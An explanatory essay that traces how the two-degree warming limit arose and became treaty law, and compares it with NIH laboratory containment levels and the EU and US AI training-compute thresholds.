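# Early expert-set numbers as anchors for later policy: the two-degree climate target, laboratory containment levels and AI compute thresholds

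## What an expert-set threshold is, and the three cases compared

An expert-set threshold is a number that a small group of specialists proposes as a dividing line for policy, usually while the risk is still hard to measure. Officials and legislators then base rules on it. Examples are the goal of keeping global warming below two degrees Celsius, the four levels of laboratory containment that American scientists and officials worked out for gene-splicing experiments between 1974 and 1976, and the amounts of computation above which European and American lawmakers place extra duties on developers of artificial intelligence (AI).

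An expert-set number can outlast the reasoning behind it. The economist William Nordhaus made one of the earliest remarks about two degrees of warming in *Can We Control Carbon Dioxide?* (1975), a working paper for the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis (IIASA) in Austria, marked "not intended for distribution outside of IIASA". He observed that temperatures "2° or 3° above the current average temperature" would take the climate outside the range of the last several hundred thousand years (quoted in Climatica's *1.5 and 2°C*). He gave a range, measured it from the temperature of his own day, and based it on past climates rather than on how much harm people could bear. The 2015 Paris Agreement uses a single figure, "well below" 2°C, measured from pre-industrial levels, which scientists usually take as the average of 1850 to 1900 (MIT's *Why did the IPCC choose 2° C as the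 goal*). By the time the American Economic Review printed the working paper, as Nordhaus (2019), two degrees had long been the world's climate goal.

Cointe, Ravon and Guérin (2011), in *2°C*, traced the two-degree target through scientific papers and negotiating texts and found no clear origin for it. Scientists had never plainly stated that warming should stop at two degrees, because they were wary of telling governments what to do. Yet the governments that drafted the Copenhagen Accord of 2009 wrote that they were recognising "the scientific view".

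The two-degree target began as a weakly supported number and later became law, but the other two cases may not follow that pattern. The biologists of the 1970s were grading precautions rather than choosing a temperature limit, and the two AI thresholds carry quite different legal weight from a climate goal. Any comparison has to separate how good the reasons for a number were from how much force it later acquired.

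### Threshold, anchor, derivation, proxy

A threshold is a number that changes what someone must do, or marks a failure, once it is crossed. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which California's governor requested, defines a threshold more narrowly, as a decision rule that gives more regulatory scrutiny to whoever exceeds a fixed value of some quantity. That definition fits AI developers and American banks, which face closer supervision once they hold $250 billion in assets. It does not fit the two-degree goal, because if warming passes two degrees, the world will have missed its target but no regulator will start to scrutinise anyone as a result.

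An anchor is an early number that later proposals copy, adjust from or argue against. Opponents can keep a number in use as an anchor, just as supporters can. When the small island states campaigned in Copenhagen, they rejected two degrees as too dangerous, but their alternative of 1.5 degrees was still a limit on temperature rise.

A derivation consists of the data, assumptions and reasoning that someone offers for a particular value, not just for having a limit. There are excellent reasons for limiting global warming, but most of them do not support choosing 2.0°C over 1.7°C or 2.5°C. Roger Pielke makes this point about the climate target in *The Two Degree Temperature Target is Arbitrary and Untethered*, and it applies equally to AI compute thresholds. Evidence that larger models tend to be more capable does not show that legal requirements should begin at 10^25 operations rather than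 at a third of that.

A proxy is a measurable quantity that stands in for a risk that is hard to measure. No proxy captures the whole risk, and Bommasani and colleagues point out that a threshold also draws a sharp line across risks that mostly vary continuously. Some proxies are closer to the harm than others. Climate scientists trace a chain from emissions to the concentration of greenhouse gases, the extra heat the planet retains, temperature, and finally effects on crops, coasts and people. Temperature is near the end of that chain, while the amount of computation that goes into an AI model is near the beginning of the chain that leads to harm from AI. A recital (an explanatory passage) to the European Union's AI Act, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, describes computation as "one of the relevant approximations for model capabilities". Capabilities are themselves only a rough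 guide to harm, which also depends on who uses a model and for what. The European Commission, the EU's executive, concedes in its guidelines that the measure is an "imperfect proxy" but holds that nothing better is currently available, according to the law firm DAC Beachcroft.

### Limits, categories and triggers

The two-degree target is a limit on an outcome. It sets a level of warming that governments want to avoid, but doesn't specify who must do what to avoid it. Maria Ivanova, a scholar of global governance, compared it to a speed limit in an interview with MIT. The comparison doesn't quite fit, because a speed limit applies to each driver, whereas all countries share one global temperature and none can exceed the limit or stay within it alone. Because the target limits an outcome, the emissions responsible are also already in the air by the time two degrees of warming is confirmed.

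The containment levels are categories that match hazards to precautions. An experimenter judges how dangerous a piece of work might be and finds the corresponding level, which specifies the practices, equipment and building required. In the scheme that the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, issued in 1976, the lowest level, P1, meant an ordinary laboratory with no special containment equipment. P4 meant a purpose-built laboratory for potentially harmful or epidemic pathogens. According to the National Library of Medicine, researchers there wore protective equipment such as full-body suits with their own air supply. The digits in P1 to P4 rank the levels rather than measure a quantity, so the complaint that a value is arbitrary applies less to them than to two degrees. A critic can instead dispute the expert judgment that put a given experiment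 at a given level.

AI compute thresholds are set on an input, training compute, which is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Crossing the threshold gives a company duties, such as testing the model for dangerous capabilities or reporting serious incidents, but it is not forbidden and need not be harmful. Bommasani and colleagues note that a developer can estimate training compute before training begins, because it has to budget for it, while test results exist only once there is a model to test, and effects on the public appear only after release. A regulator who wants precautions during training therefore has few other quantities to choose from, although training compute is only an indirect measure of the harm a model might cause.

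### Counting operations in powers of ten

Training compute is measured in FLOPs, or floating-point operations. Each is a single step of arithmetic, such as an addition or a multiplication, on numbers in the format that computers use for fractions and for very large and very small quantities. The AI Act's definition, quoted by Pinsent Masons, covers any mathematical operation on numbers in that format. Training repeatedly adjusts a model's internal numbers using a large body of data, and training compute is the total number of operations this takes. Under the AI Act, the total also includes later work to improve the model before its release, such as fine-tuning, and the generation of artificial training data. FLOPS, with a capital S, usually means operations per second, a measure of speed. According to Digital Magazin's *GPAI Sicherheitsstandards*, even official documents confuse the two.

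The totals are too long to write out, so lawmakers use powers of ten. The expression 10^25 means a 1 followed by 25 zeros, or ten million billion billion. Raising the exponent by one multiplies the number by ten, so the American figure of 10^26 is ten times the European figure of 10^25. A chip that performs 10^15 operations a second, roughly the peak rate of a leading AI chip of the early 2020s, would need more than 300 years to reach 10^25. Ten thousand of these chips running at full speed would need under twelve days to reach 10^25 and nearly four months to reach 10^26.

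Austria's regulator RTR puts the training compute of Meta's large model Llama 3 405B at about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, according to Digital Magazin. That is almost four times the European threshold but well under half the American one, so the model is presumed risky under European rules but does not meet California's definition of a frontier model.

### What "binding" can mean

People often describe all these numbers as binding, and the word covers at least five arrangements.

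The loosest way to adopt a threshold is a political declaration, in which governments announce an aim and face no penalty if they miss it. EU ministers endorsed two degrees this way in 1996, and the governments behind the Copenhagen Accord did so later. A threshold can also be a condition of public funding, which a funding body attaches to its research money. Under NIH's containment rules, a scientist who broke them risked losing a grant, but the rules did not apply to a company that took no NIH money.

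A treaty goal has the standing of international law but may impose very little on any particular country. The Paris Agreement requires its parties to prepare plans to limit their emissions, and these plans are collectively meant to achieve the temperature goal. Ivanova told MIT that "there is no global police" and no court that penalises a country for failing to deliver what it promised. A country can also leave, as the United States decided to do with effect from January 2026, according to Inside Climate News' *New UN Report Warns of Lagging Climate Action*. Cointe and colleagues observe that negotiators before Copenhagen had considered several more exacting formulations, including fixed greenhouse gas concentrations, but could agree only on the temperature, the vaguest option and the one that bound them least directly.

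With a statutory duty, a legislature attaches obligations to the number itself. American state laws define a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations, regardless of its capabilities.

European legislators chose a less direct approach, a rebuttable presumption. The AI Act regulates "high impact capabilities", and the European Commission's text of *Article 51* presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has them. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the condition, or of learning that it will. Under the European Commission's text of *Article 52*, it may argue in that notification that "exceptionally" its model poses no systemic risk, meaning, broadly, risk on a scale that could affect the whole EU market or the public at large. Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) emphasises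 that the burden of proof lies with the developer. If the Commission rejects the argument, the model counts as one with systemic risk from the moment it met the conditions. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on grounds such as its number of users or its results on capability tests. Crossing 10^25 FLOP is therefore neither strictly necessary nor strictly sufficient for the extra duties to apply.

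These arrangements are hard to rank by strength because their legal form doesn't always match their practical consequences. A government that overshoots the Paris goal faces no direct penalty, even though the goal is international law. The NIH rules were only conditions on grants, but in 1976 losing a grant could end a university biologist's line of research. The AI compute threshold creates a presumption rather than a flat duty, but a company that cannot rebut it faces obligations backed by fines.

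### Where the cases stand in late 2026

| Case | Kind | Proposer and date | Value | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warming limit | Limit on an outcome | No single proposer; Nordhaus 1975, German advisers 1995, EU ministers 1996 | 2 °C above pre-industrial levels | Treaty goal since 2015 |
| Laboratory containment | Categories matching hazards to precautions | Molecular biologists 1974–75; NIH 1976 | Four levels, P1 to P4 | Condition of public funding |
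| EU compute threshold | Trigger on an input | EU legislators, 2023 | 10^25 FLOP | Rebuttable legal presumption |
| US compute threshold | Trigger on an input | Biden administration, 2023 | 10^26 operations | Executive order, since rescinded; now a statutory duty in state laws |

After Nordhaus, experts at a 1987 meeting in Bellagio proposed two degrees as an upper limit. The German Advisory Council on Global Change (WBGU) supplied a derivation in 1995, and EU ministers adopted the figure a year later. It remains in the Paris Agreement, beside the stricter aim of 1.5 degrees. The United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP) projected in its *Emissions Gap Report 2025* (2025) that warming this century would exceed both limits, reaching 2.3 to 2.5 degrees if countries carried out their pledges in full and 2.8 degrees under current policies. In a later report, which Climate Analytics' *UNEP climate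 overshoot report 'risks being call to apathy, not to arms'* (2026) dates to 2 September 2026, UNEP treated a breach of 1.5 degrees as inevitable. Health Policy Watch's *World Has Missed 1.5C Warming Target, UN Declares* puts the remaining allowance for that goal at 130 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide, or about three years of emissions at the present rate.

The containment levels began with the scientists doing the experiments. In 1974 a committee under the biochemist Paul Berg called for a pause in some of the work. A conference at Asilomar in California sketched graded precautions in 1975, and the NIH director, Donald Fredrickson, released the official guidelines in 1976. Laboratories still sort their work into four levels, now called BSL-1 to BSL-4, though the levels assigned to particular experiments have changed much more than the scale itself.

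Both compute figures date from 2023. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 introduced 10^26 into American policy as a threshold for reporting to the federal government. His successor rescinded the order in January 2025, but the figure remains in state law. EU legislators wrote 10^25 into the AI Act and called it an "initial threshold" that should change with the technology, but it has not changed yet. The journalist Luca Bertuzzi reported in April that tens of models were likely to pass it within months, and that the Commission had not committed to updating it, although experts and EU governments had urged it to do so (*AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, 2026). Amendments to the Act that took effect on 27 July 2026 did not change the figure. Six days later, according to the timetable in Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), the Commission gained the power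 to fine developers of general-purpose models.

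## How the two-degree figure was derived

Nordhaus told IIASA (2019) that he became interested in climate change when the climatologist Allan Murphy, his office mate at the institute, asked whether he knew about the subject. He answered "a little bit, not much", then taught himself enough to add carbon dioxide to an energy model he had already built. The model could find the cheapest way to stay under a limit on carbon dioxide, but someone had to choose the limit. Nordhaus wrote in 1975 that he knew of no earlier attempt to suggest a reasonable one.

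### Nordhaus and the range of past climates

Nordhaus started from the principle that the effects of carbon dioxide should stay "well within the normal range of long-term climatic variation". He reported that global temperature had varied by about 5°C between distinct climates and was already at the high end of that range by 1975, so he put the edge only two or three degrees away. Read strictly, the principle calls for a limit below two degrees, since a world at the edge of the range is not well within it. Nordhaus repeated the passage two years later in *Strategies for the Control of Carbon Dioxide* (1977). The later version, as quoted in *Three Views of Two Degrees* (Jaeger and Jaeger, 2010), omits the word "well".

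The limit Nordhaus put into his model was a doubling of the carbon dioxide in the air, not a temperature rise of two degrees. According to the studies he had read, a doubling would warm the surface by 0.6 to 2.4°C. He thought this would probably change the climate no more than the random variations of the last few thousand years had. He also thought the damage could be undone, because the concentration would fall once people stopped burning fossil fuels, and because carbon dioxide could be removed from the air, at a price.

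Doubling the carbon dioxide in the atmosphere keeps warming within two degrees only if climate sensitivity, the long-run warming that a doubling causes, is about two degrees or less. Cointe and colleagues put the later "best guess" at 2.5 to 3 degrees. On that estimate, the doubling that Nordhaus actually used as his limit would cause more warming than the two-degree limit he is remembered for.

Nordhaus also ran the model with a looser limit and a tighter one. For the 25 years centred on 2020, the doubling limit required emissions about 18 percent below the uncontrolled path, while the tighter limit, a 50 percent increase, required emissions about 73 percent below it. He called his way of setting standards "deeply unsatisfactory", on both empirical and theoretical grounds, and the standards themselves "rough guesses". He was not even certain that he had judged the desirable direction of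 change correctly.

The 1977 paper added a diagram that plots past and projected temperatures against an estimate of the highest level of the last 100,000 years. Jaeger and Jaeger reproduce the diagram and regard it as the first suggestion of two degrees as a critical limit. Its baseline is the average temperature from 1850 to 1884, while the baseline in the paper's text is "the current average temperature". The world had warmed by a few tenths of a degree between the two baselines, so a two-degree rise from each would reach a slightly different temperature.

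Later evidence supported the factual part of the argument. Ice drilled at Vostok in Antarctica provided a much better record of past temperatures, and Jaeger and Jaeger conclude from it that the world has hardly ever been much more than two degrees warmer than around 1800 during the last 100,000 years. They are less convinced by the step from "natural" to "acceptable". The natural range also includes an ice-covered Europe and changes in sea level of more than 100 metres, which nobody would accept as the result of a policy. The argument is stronger at the warm end, because present-day ecosystems have not recently had to cope with anything hotter.

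### Bellagio, the traffic light and the 1990 report

The remark had little influence on climate policy for about a decade. Cointe and colleagues, following the geographer Samuel Randalls's 2010 history of the target, write that two degrees was first proposed internationally as an upper limit at a 1987 conference in Bellagio, Italy. The Advisory Group on Greenhouse Gases, an expert body under two United Nations agencies and the International Council of Scientific Unions, organised the conference.

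Pier Vellinga and Rob Swart then made the figure part of a climate strategy, which they proposed in articles of 1990 and 1991. The strategy had "a goal, a route and a start", meaning a long-term objective, an emissions path leading to it, and immediate action. To set the goal, they graded the effects of warming with a "traffic light" and put the threshold of dangerous climate change at two degrees. Cointe and colleagues judge that the pair chose the value more or less arbitrarily, to show how such a scheme could work. The scheme needs a threshold, and a reader who accepts the scheme easily accepts the number too.

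The Advisory Group's report, *Targets and indicators of climatic change* (edited by Rijsberman and Swart, 1990), presented two degrees as a limit beyond which "the risks of grave damage to ecosystems, and of non-linear responses" would increase rapidly. (A non-linear response is one out of proportion to its cause, such as the sudden failure of an ocean current after long, gradual warming.) The Advisory Group argued from the expected effects of further warming, rather than from what the planet had already been through, as Nordhaus had. Jaeger and Jaeger point out that the two arguments are compatible.

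The report set a stricter limit of one degree alongside the two-degree limit. It also proposed the rate of warming, the rise in sea level and the concentration of greenhouse gases as indicators that governments could have chosen instead. With an indicator such as the rate of warming, governments would have known much sooner whether they were on course, because warming can exceed a limit on its rate decades before it exceeds a limit on the total.

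According to the preface of the Stockholm Environment Institute (SEI) report, the contributors met reviewers in Rotterdam from 25 to 27 April 1990, reached a consensus on indicators and targets, including these figures, and wrote the executive summary. They acknowledged important uncertainties and gave them as a reason to "periodically review and adjust targets". The consensus is evidence of what informed people found reasonable in 1990, but it is not a derivation of the figures.

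Several of the early citations that made two degrees look well supported lead back to the same few people. Swart co-wrote the traffic-light articles, co-edited the 1990 report, and had already written a chapter with de Boois, *Targets for climatic change* (1989). The French weather service's catalogue entry for Rijsberman and Swart also names Vellinga.

### The German arithmetic of 1995

The German government's advisory council, WBGU, published the first derivation that a reader can check line by line. It appeared in *Szenario zur Ableitung globaler CO2-Reduktionsziele und Umsetzungsstrategien* (1995), a statement for the first conference of the parties to the United Nations climate convention, in Berlin. WBGU first decided what changes in climate people and nature could tolerate, and then calculated which emissions would keep the world within those limits. Most earlier studies had assumed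 a path of emissions and calculated the climate that would follow.

WBGU based its bounds on two principles, the "preservation of creation" and the avoidance of unreasonable costs. For the first, it looked at the range of global average temperatures in the recent geological past, which had shaped present-day ecosystems. The lowest average was 10.4°C, in the last ice age, and the highest was 16.1°C, in the warm period before it. WBGU widened this range by half a degree at each end, which made the tolerable maximum 16.6°C. The global average in 1995 was 15.3°C, which left room for 1.3 degrees of further warming. Jaeger and Jaeger add the 0.7 degrees by which the world had warmed since pre-industrial times, which gives a limit of 2.0 degrees.

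Writing *m* for the half-degree margin, the whole calculation is:

limit above pre-industrial = (16.1 + *m*) − (15.3 − 0.7) = 1.5 + *m*

| Margin *m* | Tolerable maximum | Warming left in 1995 | Limit above pre-industrial |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 °C | 16.1 °C | 0.8 °C | 1.5 °C |
| 0.5 °C (WBGU's choice) | 16.6 °C | 1.3 °C | 2.0 °C |
| 1.0 °C | 17.1 °C | 1.8 °C | 2.5 °C |

Of the two degrees, 1.5 come from the geological record and the other 0.5 from the margin. (The Paris Agreement's stricter aim is also 1.5 degrees, but this is a coincidence.) The limit depends just as directly on the other inputs. If the warmest earlier period was 0.2 degrees cooler than WBGU believed, the limit also drops by 0.2 degrees. But researchers can in principle use better measurements to correct a past temperature, which they cannot do for the margin.

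WBGU gave very little justification for the widening. In the main text it called this a precaution, and in an appendix it said that it had drawn the acceptable range as generously as possible. Precaution would normally make a tolerable range narrower, but WBGU was guarding against exaggerating what climate policy would have to achieve. It wrote that it had set all its limits wide for this reason, and that the cuts it calculated were therefore a minimum.

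A generous margin makes sense when the aim is to make the case for action hard to dispute. WBGU found that even its wide window required carbon dioxide emissions to fall almost to zero over several centuries, and anyone who preferred a narrower window would have to accept cuts at least that deep. But this reasoning fails once governments treat the edge of the window as a target, because policy then permits the extra half a degree of warming that the margin added.

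WBGU acknowledged that ideas about desirable ecological and economic conditions naturally entered into its choice of range. The English summary, *Scenario for the derivation of global CO2-reduction targets and implementation strategies* (1995), describes the analysis as having the character of a "Gedankenexperiment", or thought experiment. The council claimed to derive emission targets, as the title indicates, with the temperature limit as one of its assumptions.

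### The speed limit that went with it

The second principle, avoiding unreasonable costs, led to a separate limit on the speed of warming. WBGU reported that economists expected serious social disruption if climate costs reached 3 to 5 percent of gross world product, and it took 5 percent as the maximum tolerable cost. For comparison, it noted that transfers from western to eastern Germany were then about 5 percent of German national product.

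To turn that percentage into a rate of warming, WBGU began with published estimates that a doubling of carbon dioxide would cost 1 to 2 percent of world product a year. In its climate models, such a doubling meant warming of about 0.2 degrees a decade. The estimates left out droughts, floods and storms, and interactions with other environmental damage. WBGU thought that 5 percent was a realistic figure for the cost of warming at 0.2 degrees a decade once these were included, and it called assumptions of this kind an "educated guess".

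The permitted speed also fell near the temperature limit. WBGU assumed that costs rise with the square of the rate of warming, and that within one degree of the maximum they rise further, in inverse proportion to the distance left. Holding costs at 5 percent then gives

maximum rate = 0.2 × √*d* degrees per decade

where *d* is the distance to the maximum in degrees, for any *d* below one. With a quarter of a degree left, the world could warm by only 0.1 degrees a decade, and at 16.6°C it could not warm at all. WBGU's actual proposal was therefore stricter than its best-known number. A world that rushed up to two degrees and then stopped would have stayed within the temperature limit and broken the other one.

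WBGU used these bounds and a simplified carbon-cycle model to calculate that all future emissions of carbon dioxide must total less than about 1,600 billion tonnes of carbon. Other plausible model settings raised this limit to about 2,000 billion tonnes. *The tolerable windows approach*, a follow-up paper that used WBGU's assumptions, obtained about 1,550 billion tonnes and expressed the temperature limit as two degrees above the pre-industrial level.

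That restatement changed the baseline but not the temperature. In other cases, the same figure on a different baseline meant a different temperature. Cointe and colleagues point out that in 2001 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments, published a chart of climate risks, nicknamed the "burning embers", on which most categories turned red at about two degrees. Its baseline was 1990. The version that Jaeger and Jaeger reproduce shows 0.6 degrees of earlier warming, so two degrees on its scale is 2.6 degrees above pre-industrial levels. EU ministers had adopted the European target in 1996 with a pre-industrial baseline, so a reader who took the chart as support for it would have been off by 0.6 degrees, which is more than WBGU's entire margin.

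### Who originated the figure

The economist Richard Tol argued in 2007 that the target first appeared in WBGU's statement. According to Jaeger and Jaeger, he knew that other researchers had traced it to Nordhaus in the 1970s but rejected this after checking a 1991 Nordhaus paper, which does not mention two degrees. Jaeger and Jaeger respond by citing Nordhaus's 1975 text and 1977 diagram. They are right at least about which came first, since the number was in print two decades before WBGU's statement.

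It is less clear whether Nordhaus proposed two degrees as a target. According to Cointe and colleagues, Randalls reads the doubling of carbon dioxide concentration and the two-degree rise as a reference case for economic modelling, which implied no view about how much warming was acceptable. The 1975 paper partly supports this reading, since Nordhaus says he is testing "arbitrarily given standards". But he also calls a doubling a "reasonable upper limit" and gives reasons for it, which he would not need to do for a mere modelling assumption. The fairest reading is that he tentatively proposed a limit on concentration and mentioned two or three degrees in the course of reaching it.

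On its web page for the 1990 report, the Stockholm Environment Institute calls Rijsberman and Swart "the key source" of the two-degree target in international policy. The institute published the report and has an interest in saying so, but the claim is plausible if it means that this was the first full report to set out two degrees as a limit for governments. Jaeger and Jaeger give WBGU a more political role. In their account, the physicist Hans Joachim Schellnhuber, later the council's chairman, persuaded Angela Merkel, then Germany's environment minister, and so began the process that made the target known worldwide.

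Cointe and colleagues found no clear origin for the two-degree figure, but think that decades of work on climate sensitivity, the warming expected from a doubling of atmospheric carbon dioxide, laid the groundwork for it. Svante Arrhenius was already estimating this warming at 4°C in 1910, and the later range of 1.5 to 4.5°C made two degrees a familiar figure in discussions of what a doubling would do. The figure then appeared in different places for different purposes, until it had been cited so often that it seemed established. This account fits the record better than one that credits a single founder, although the proposals made around 1990 did have authors in common.

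### Scientific and economic objections

Tol's main criticism of the European Union's case for the two-degree target was that its arguments were thin and its choice of studies selective. He concluded that the target was unfounded. He also noted that cost-benefit studies generally favoured looser limits.

Jaeger and Jaeger, who support the target, concede much of this. They first consider the idea that two degrees is the threshold for a catastrophe, such as the breakdown of the Atlantic circulation that helps to warm northern Europe. Experts put the probability of a breakdown this century at anywhere from 0 to 80 percent, and simulations suggested that the world could avoid one by keeping warming below 2.5 degrees. The same research estimated surprisingly little economic damage, with the worst effects in fishing. These findings would allow a limit above two degrees. But an argument made in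 2008 by the climatologist James Hansen and colleagues would require a lower one: two degrees might eventually raise the sea by more than 30 metres, over thousands of years, and the concentration of carbon dioxide was already too high.

Cost-benefit analysis doesn't yield the two-degree figure either. It sets the limit at the point where avoiding a little more warming would cost as much as the damage prevented. Showing that total benefits exceed total costs doesn't identify that point, because many limits can pass that test. In 2005 EU ministers cited IPCC figures to argue that the benefits of a two-degree limit outweighed its costs. In a rough calculation from the same figures, Jaeger and Jaeger found that tightening the limit from 2.5 to 2 degrees would save about 0.5 percent of world output in 2100 and cost about 0.07 percent. By those numbers, the ministers should have chosen a much lower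 limit, of one degree or even half a degree.

The result depends heavily on discounting, the practice of giving future costs and benefits less weight than present ones. Nordhaus, who first published the two-degree figure, did not end up recommending it. Using discounting, he and Joseph Boyer calculated in 2000 that the best path for warming would pass two degrees towards the end of this century and keep rising.

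In 2016, Reto Knutti and other climate scientists wrote in *Nature Geoscience* that the public wrongly believed scientists had identified two degrees as a safe limit. They argued that no scientific assessment had clearly defended it as safe and that science alone could not settle the question. They still thought global temperature was the best quantity to use for a target. The IPCC's own practice supports their argument. Jaeger and Jaeger overstate the point when they say that no IPCC document had ever discussed the limit, because Cointe and colleagues quote a passage from 2001 that mentions it. But that passage treats two degrees as a decision of the European Union and says that it implies no agreement on whether the level is desirable.

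Defenders of the target reply that the critics are asking for something impossible, because harm from warming mostly grows gradually, different people suffer at different points, and nothing in the physics marks where "dangerous" begins. Any limit therefore includes a value judgement about how much harm is too much and for whom. Jaeger and Jaeger add that scientists should not be embarrassed to propose one, since a statement can both describe and recommend. For example, someone who learns that a friend is sick and sees no reason to do anything has not understood the word "sick". They defend two degrees itself on a separate ground, that countries need a common number to coordinate on.

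The reply answers the complaint that two degrees isn't a discovery. It does less to justify choosing two degrees over 1.5 or 2.5, since it would defend those figures equally well. Value judgements can also be argued well or badly. WBGU could have explained how much extra risk its half degree added, who would bear it and why that was acceptable, so that others could dispute its reasons.

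## How two degrees entered treaty law and was tightened to 1.5

Two degrees first became official policy as part of an EU negotiating position. In June 1996, a year after WBGU published its calculation, EU environment ministers agreed in Luxembourg on the position they would take to a United Nations climate conference in Geneva the next month, according to the British minister John Gummer's answer in Hansard (1996), the record of Parliament. In the text quoted by Cointe and colleagues, the ministers set two degrees above the pre-industrial level as the most the world should warm on average. They added that countries should "therefore" take carbon dioxide concentrations below 550 parts per million (ppm) as a guide for their efforts. They cited the serious risk of such an increase and "particularly the very high rate of change". WBGU had proposed a separate limit on the rate, but the ministers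 limited only the total increase in that sentence.

In Geneva, the Irish environment minister, Brendan Howlin, spoke for the EU. According to Earth Negotiations Bulletin, which reports on United Nations environmental talks, he offered the conference the 550 ppm figure as a guide.

### Two degrees and 550 parts per million

The ministers' "therefore" presents 550 ppm as a consequence of two degrees, and a short calculation can test it. Each doubling of carbon dioxide adds about the same amount of warming, so

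warming = *S* × log₂(*C* / 278)

where *C* is the concentration in ppm, 278 is the pre-industrial concentration and *S* is climate sensitivity in degrees. The result is the warming at equilibrium, after the oceans have caught up with the air. The IPCC's *Fourth Assessment Report* (2007) uses the same formula with 280 in place of 278, and a best estimate for *S* of about 3.

| Climate sensitivity *S* | Warming at 550 ppm | Concentration that gives 2 °C |
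|---|---|---|
| 1.5 °C | 1.5 °C | 700 ppm |
| 2.0 °C | 2.0 °C | 556 ppm |
| 2.5 °C | 2.5 °C | 484 ppm |
| 3.0 °C | 3.0 °C | 441 ppm |
| 4.5 °C | 4.4 °C | 378 ppm |

With a climate sensitivity of three degrees, 550 ppm leads to about three degrees of warming, and a two-degree limit requires about 441 ppm. Nordhaus's figures have the same mismatch, since 550 ppm is roughly double the pre-industrial concentration.

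The 550 ppm figure doesn't follow from the two-degree limit. A government that used it as a guide would have been planning to overshoot its own limit by half a degree to a degree. In the ministers' defence, they wrote "lower than" 550 ppm, which includes 441 ppm. The temperature in 2100 would also be below its equilibrium level, because the oceans warm slowly. And the IPCC's best estimate of climate sensitivity in 1996 was 2.5 degrees, which brings the warming at 550 ppm down to about two and a half degrees.

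The calculation also understates the warming to expect from the ministers' 550 ppm of carbon dioxide, because it leaves out methane and the other greenhouse gases. Scientists usually include these by converting them into the amount of carbon dioxide that would have the same effect, written CO2-eq. In 2007 the IPCC associated 485 to 570 ppm of carbon dioxide alone with eventual warming of 3.2 to 4.0 degrees, with the other gases included in the warming estimate. It put the level for two degrees at about 450 ppm CO2-eq. Six years earlier, in a passage that Cointe and colleagues reproduce, IPCC authors had equated the EU's two degrees with 550 ppm CO2-eq, or 450 ppm of carbon dioxide alone, which is 100 ppm below the ministers' figure.

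The 550 ppm figure also influenced what researchers studied. In the same 2001 passage, the IPCC notes that earlier modelling studies had used it as a benchmark, and suggests that this may have been because politicians referred to it so often. By 2007 the IPCC counted 118 scenario studies in the band that includes 550 ppm of carbon dioxide, and only 18 in the band leading to 2.4 to 2.8 degrees. Two degrees was at the bottom of the strictest band. If climate sensitivity proved high, none of the scenarios in that chapter would meet the two-degree limit.

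Cointe and colleagues found that by the time of the Copenhagen talks, people mostly paired two degrees with a greenhouse gas concentration of 450 ppm instead of 550. The temperature target had not changed, but the lower concentration made it much harder to meet.

### A European position, 1997 to 2008

For several years after Geneva, negotiators hardly discussed long-term goals. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 gave industrialised countries emission targets for the period up to 2012. Beyond that, governments had only the 1992 climate convention's aim of preventing "dangerous anthropogenic interference with the climate system", a phrase nobody had defined.

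The European Commission revived the two-degree target early in 2005, and the heads of government of the 25 member states endorsed it that March. The sentence they agreed on no longer included 550 ppm. The Commission had instead set out the likelihood of staying under two degrees at several concentrations. This was a sounder way to relate concentration to warming, since climate sensitivity is uncertain and any concentration carries some risk of passing the limit.

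Few others wanted a numerical target. Over the next two years the EU put its proposal to the United Nations talks several times, but according to Cointe and colleagues only the Alliance of Small Island States (AOSIS) responded to it, calling it inadequate. At Bali in 2007 governments agreed to negotiate a "long-term global goal" for cutting emissions but did not set a figure.

When the IPCC published its report on the effects of warming in April 2007, Stavros Dimas, the EU's environment commissioner, said that it gave further backing to the two-degree objective, according to a European Commission press release (2007). In a speech to an IPCC meeting, carried by the Czech news site Ekolist, he called two degrees the EU's "starting point" and said that even a 50/50 chance of keeping to it would require global emissions to peak around 2020 and then fall to as much as 50% below their 1990 level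 by 2050. Cointe and colleagues observe that political discussion of these paths usually left the probabilities out.

### How a European choice became "the scientific view"

The IPCC's 2007 report is careful to say who had chosen two degrees. It explains that science can only partly settle what counts as dangerous interference, because the question "inherently involves normative judgements". The report then lists several expert proposals, including the Advisory Group's two degrees from 1990 and a 2006 paper by James Hansen and colleagues that put the danger line at one degree above the temperature of 2000. Its one example of governments defining an acceptable level for themselves is the EU's decision of 2005.

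Two years later the leaders of the G8 (2009), the group of large industrial powers, met at L'Aquila in Italy. In their declaration they praised the same IPCC report as the most comprehensive assessment of the science, and in the next sentence they recognised "the broad scientific view" that warming should not exceed two degrees. A reader would naturally assume that this view was the IPCC's. The United States had been reluctant to accept the figure until then, according to SAnews' *G8 leaders lower target of emission reduction* (2009).

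The next day, also at L'Aquila, the G8 countries met China, India, Brazil and other large economies as the Major Economies Forum. The text they agreed, printed in the White House's *Declaration of the Leaders* (2009), repeats the G8's sentence without the word "broad". DW's *Big climate deal* (2009) reported that these countries had accepted for the first time the scientific contention that more than two degrees would be catastrophic, although the leaders had not mentioned catastrophe.

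Some governments and campaigners objected to the claim of agreement. The advocacy group Third World Network complained that the G8 was trying to present two degrees as a consensus, and named the small island states and the least developed countries among those who disagreed. In December, at the Copenhagen conference, a working text still had the phrase "the broad scientific view" in square brackets, which negotiators put around wording they have not agreed. The limit was also in brackets, with 2, 1.5 and 1 degree as the options. The text, which has no formal standing, is in *Work undertaken by the Conference of the Parties at its fifteenth session* (2010), a document of the United Nations climate convention (UNFCCC).

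A smaller group of leaders then wrote their own document, the UNFCCC's *Copenhagen Accord* (2009). They recognised "the scientific view that the increase in global temperature should be below 2 degrees", without brackets or alternatives. They also cited the IPCC's 2007 report as documenting the need for deep emissions cuts, with a view to staying below two degrees. The EU had chosen the limit and the IPCC had reported it as the EU's choice, but governments now attributed it to science and cited the IPCC's report as their reference.

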